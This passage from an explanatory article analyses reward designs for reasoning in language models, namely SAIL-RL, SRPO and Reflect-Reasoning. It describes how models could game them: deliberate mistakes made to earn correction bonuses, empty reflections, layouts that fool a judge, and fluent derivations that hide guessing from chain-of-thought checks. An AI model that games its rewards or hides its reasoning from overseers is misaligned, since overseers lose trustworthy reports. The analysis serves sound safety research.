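| Output | Judgement | Thinking | Answer | Average of the three | Product | Total *R* with correct tags |
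|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| One failed check, right answer | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| Irrelevant text in the think section, right answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.1 |

In the third row, a lucky guess after irrelevant text gets two thirds of the available reward under averaging, but under the product it gets only the 0.1 for its tags, the same as a wrong answer. An output with an empty think section and a right answer would also be in this row, though it earned full marks under the format and accuracy rules used in many other experiments.

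Shu and colleagues call the design a "zero-tolerance penalty", but that applies to each factor, not to each check within the thinking score. An output that includes an invented detail of the image, but passes the other two checks and gets the right answer, still earns 0.7. Suppose the other three outputs in its group are wrong and earn 0.1 each. The group mean is 0.25, so the flawed output has an advantage of +0.45 before any division by the standard deviation, and training reinforces it. Even if one of the others is fully sound and earns 1.0, the flawed output stays above the mean. The three checks would also have to be multiplied together for one failure to cancel the reward.

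In tests of the researchers' 8-billion-parameter model, the product led to higher accuracy than averaging. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, accuracy was 49.4% with the product and 46.1% with the average. It was 63.8% compared with 60.7% on the logic benchmark LogicVista, and 66.1% compared with 63.8% on MMMU, which has questions from many subjects.

A version trained only on right answers scored 47.3% on MathVision and 61.4% on LogicVista. Both scores are lower than with the product reward and about one point higher than with the averaged reward, though that gap may be noise. So judging the reasoning showed no benefit on these two benchmarks when the model could make up for a poor reasoning score elsewhere.

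The full method was modestly more accurate than the version trained on right answers, by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four benchmarks. The consistency score, which measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, is more relevant here. It stayed almost perfect throughout training with the thinking reward but fell in the later stages without it, which Shu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The full method's high score is partly expected, since training rewarded consistency. The decline is more informative, because it suggests that answers can stop following from the reasoning when only the answer earns a reward.

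Shu and colleagues also found that yes-or-no checks worked 2.1 to 4.4 points better than scores on a continuous scale. They argue that a judge can't reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, and that the resulting noise makes training less stable. The choice of judge mattered less. With GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge, accuracy on MathVision was 49.7%, 49.4% and 48.4%, respectively.

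The judgement score clearly affected when the model reasoned. On OCRBench, which mostly tests reading text in images, the model trained without this score used the think section for 47.6% of questions. The model trained with it did so for 7.5% of OCRBench questions and 99.8% of MathVision questions. The labels therefore seem to have had a more direct effect on when the model reasoned than rewards for brevity or correctness had in other experiments, though someone has to label each question.

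### Rewarding reflection that changes the answer

Another way to reward a section is to measure the answer before and after it. The *SRPO* method for vision-language models (unrelated to the large-scale training report of the same name) requires a first solution, a reflection and a second solution. The researchers used it to train Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

Two of its rewards concern the reflection. The model gets 0.25 for putting the reflection inside the right tags, which is an ordinary format reward. It also gets an effectiveness reward based on its two answers: 0.5 if the second corrects a wrong first answer, 0.25 if it keeps a right one, 0 if it fails to fix a wrong one, and −0.25 if it replaces a right one with a wrong one. The model also gets 0.5 for using think tags and 0.5 for a right first answer.

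| First answer | Second answer | Think tags and first answer | Reflection tags | Effectiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The effectiveness reward alone would encourage a model to make a mistake on purpose and then correct it, because a correction earns twice as much as keeping a right answer. Adding a reward for the first answer prevents this, because a deliberate mistake, once corrected, then earns 1.25 in total, less than the 1.50 for getting the answer right both times.

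Empty reflection is harder to rule out. If the first answer is right, "This looks fine" between the reflection tags earns the same 0.50 as a careful check that finds nothing wrong. If the first answer is wrong, the model earns more only if its second answer is right, but it can get there by starting over without finding its mistake. Reflection that finds errors should still earn more on average than a fresh attempt. The incentive to look for errors is strongest on problems the model often gets wrong at first but can fix.

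The output can also earn a small bonus, up to 0.1, for its total length. The bonus peaks when the whole output is twice as long as the first solution and shrinks if it is shorter or longer. An output that adds almost nothing to its first solution loses nearly all of the bonus, which discourages empty reflection a little. But repeating the first solution word for word would earn the full bonus.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

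| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.4% |
| Plain GRPO | 49.8% |
| Full method | 53.5% |
| Without the effectiveness reward | 52.0% |
| Without the length bonus | 53.1% |
| Without fine-tuning on reflections | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning on reflections only | 46.6% |

Removing the effectiveness reward lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The model trained without it still had the reward for reflection tags, the length bonus and the fine-tuning, and it scored 2.2 points above plain GRPO. Rewarding the outcome of the reflection therefore helped, but much of the gain remained without it. The fine-tuning examples are one likely reason. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them by reflecting on 10,000 of the model's own attempts, about 70% of them wrong, with the right answer available. Like other reasoning written after the answer, these examples may show a confidence that the trained model has no basis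 for. The accuracy figures don't measure how often a reflection found a real error.

### When no answer key exists

The effectiveness reward needs a known right answer. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, 2026) adapted the idea to requests that have none, such as requests for advice that should follow a set of written principles. They trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to write a draft, assess it against principles in the prompt, and decide whether to keep it or to write a critique and a new version.

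A format score rewards valid tags and a decision that matches what follows. The rest of the reward comes mostly from another model's comparisons. That model compares the draft with a response from the original, untrained model, and the draft scores +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It also compares the revision with the draft, and the revision scores +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −λ for a loss, where the researchers can set λ below 1. Keeping the draft scores 0 on this second comparison. An output that wins both comparisons gets a bonus of 2. Further terms rank the final responses within the group and penalize length beyond 512 tokens.

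Each part also has a weight. The table shows what the comparisons would add up to if every weight were 1 and λ were 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

| Draft against the original model | What the model does next | Total from the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Revises, and the revision wins | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| Wins | Keeps the draft | 1 |
| Wins | Revises, and the revision loses | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
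| Loses | Revises, and the revision wins | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| Loses | Keeps the draft | −1 |

The comparison with the original model has the same purpose as the reward for the first answer in *SRPO*. Without the comparison, the model could write a poor draft so that any revision looked like an improvement. The value of λ determines how readily the model revises. With λ at 0.5 and no ties, revising earns a positive reward on average if the revision wins more than one time in three, and the bonus lowers that threshold. With λ at 1 and no bonus, the revision would have to win more than half the time.

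The trained models revised in more than 90% of cases on the researchers' test sets, which were designed to create conflicts with the principles. The original models, prompted to go through the same steps, revised in 21% to 99% of cases. For principles not in the training data, another judge preferred the trained models' responses to those of the original models in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, and to those of the prompted version in 66.8% to 86.9%.

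Part of this advantage came from revising more often. When Bell and colleagues compared only cases where both versions revised, the trained models won between 55.0% and 82.9% of the time. For the two Olmo models, the confidence intervals included 50%, so it isn't clear that they revised any better. Reinforcement learning improved the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model beyond fine-tuning, raising its win rate against the original model from 78.2% to 94.7%.

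The judge compares drafts, revisions and final responses, but does not score the content of the critique. Apart from the length penalty, a one-line critique would therefore earn the same as a careful one if the revisions that followed were equally good. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their results "cannot disprove" reward hacking in which the final responses are not faithful to the reasoning. As with *InftyThink+* summaries, the critique has to be useful to affect the reward, but the model could find a better response without relying on it.

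### What a judge costs

Using a model as a judge avoids the loophole in a string match but introduces the judge's own weaknesses. In a 2026 case study, a model learned a layout that biased its judge, and only 6.7% of the answers marked correct contained the reference answer. The layout that a format reward encourages to make grading easier can also mislead the grader.

How much harm a fooled judge does depends on whether anything else checks the output. In the formula by Shu and colleagues, a fooled judge can raise the thinking score to 1, but if a program checks the answer, a wrong answer still multiplies that score by zero. If the judge passed every think section, the thinking score would always be 1, and training would reward only the judgement and the answer. The method would no longer protect the reasoning, but the answers would still have to be right. Bell and colleagues have no such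 safeguard, because their judge decides what counts as better.

The researchers took two useful precautions. They trained with GPT models as judges and evaluated with Claude Opus 4.8, so that a trained model couldn't win simply by exploiting one judge's preferences. They also hired 162 people to compare responses. In the comparisons that people rated, most raters preferred the trained model's response 85.3% of the time, while the judge preferred it 91.3% of the time. The gap suggests a small bias in the judge, though the confidence intervals overlap. The final responses were about twice as long as the prompted version's, and length can sway both people and models, but the win rates hardly changed when the researchers compared only shorter responses.

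Another drawback of judging the reasoning is that penalizing what a model writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide a behavior rather than stop it. A model that loses reward for writing "I am guessing" can guess less often, or it can write a derivation to justify its guess. The consistency check in *SAIL-RL* would catch a crude derivation, but a fluent one that leads to the guess might pass all three checks.

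### Is a tag check training on the reasoning?

This risk is why some developers do not show their graders the chain of thought. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that its automated graders do not have access to it. Published methods from other developers vary. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning to its safety grader but not to its helpfulness grader. Shu and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance's Douyin, used Gemini to assess the reasoning. Yan and colleagues, several of them at Ant Group, scored only the final answer and, in one version, the number of rounds.

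Whether a tag check breaks a rule like OpenAI's depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. The check needs access to the output, and the advantage computed from its reward applies to every token in the think section, but both are also true of a reward for right answers. If changing the probability of the reasoning text counted as training on the reasoning, nearly all reinforcement learning of these models would count.

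A more useful test is to replace the reasoning with different text, keep the tags and the answer the same, and check whether the reward changes. A pure tag check gives the same reward, so it doesn't train on the content of the reasoning and can't penalize a model for admitting that it guessed. Minimum lengths, counts of step markers and the reward for three words in the six-section template come closer to training on content because they depend on the text, but a model can satisfy them without hiding anything. A ban on particular phrases is riskier because it could be harmful if it blocks an admission, though it could be harmless if it blocks a placeholder.

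The content checks give different results on this test. *SAIL-RL* clearly trains on the reasoning, because changing a single sentence of it can change Gemini's verdict. The effectiveness reward in *SRPO* doesn't, since it uses only the two answers. *Reflect-Reasoning* does so in part, because its judge scores the draft but never the critique. The draft is part of the reasoning trace that Bell and colleagues want people to be able to audit.

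Making a later step depend on the section is therefore the safer addition for a developer who wants sections to be both useful and candid. It gives the model a reason to write down what it needs and no direct reason to leave out what a judge would dislike. It doesn't guarantee that people can read the result. The *InftyThink+* model performs better with its own summaries, which could be because the notes are clearer or because they use a private shorthand. Telling these apart would require testing whether people, or a model that hasn't trained with the writer, can continue from the notes.
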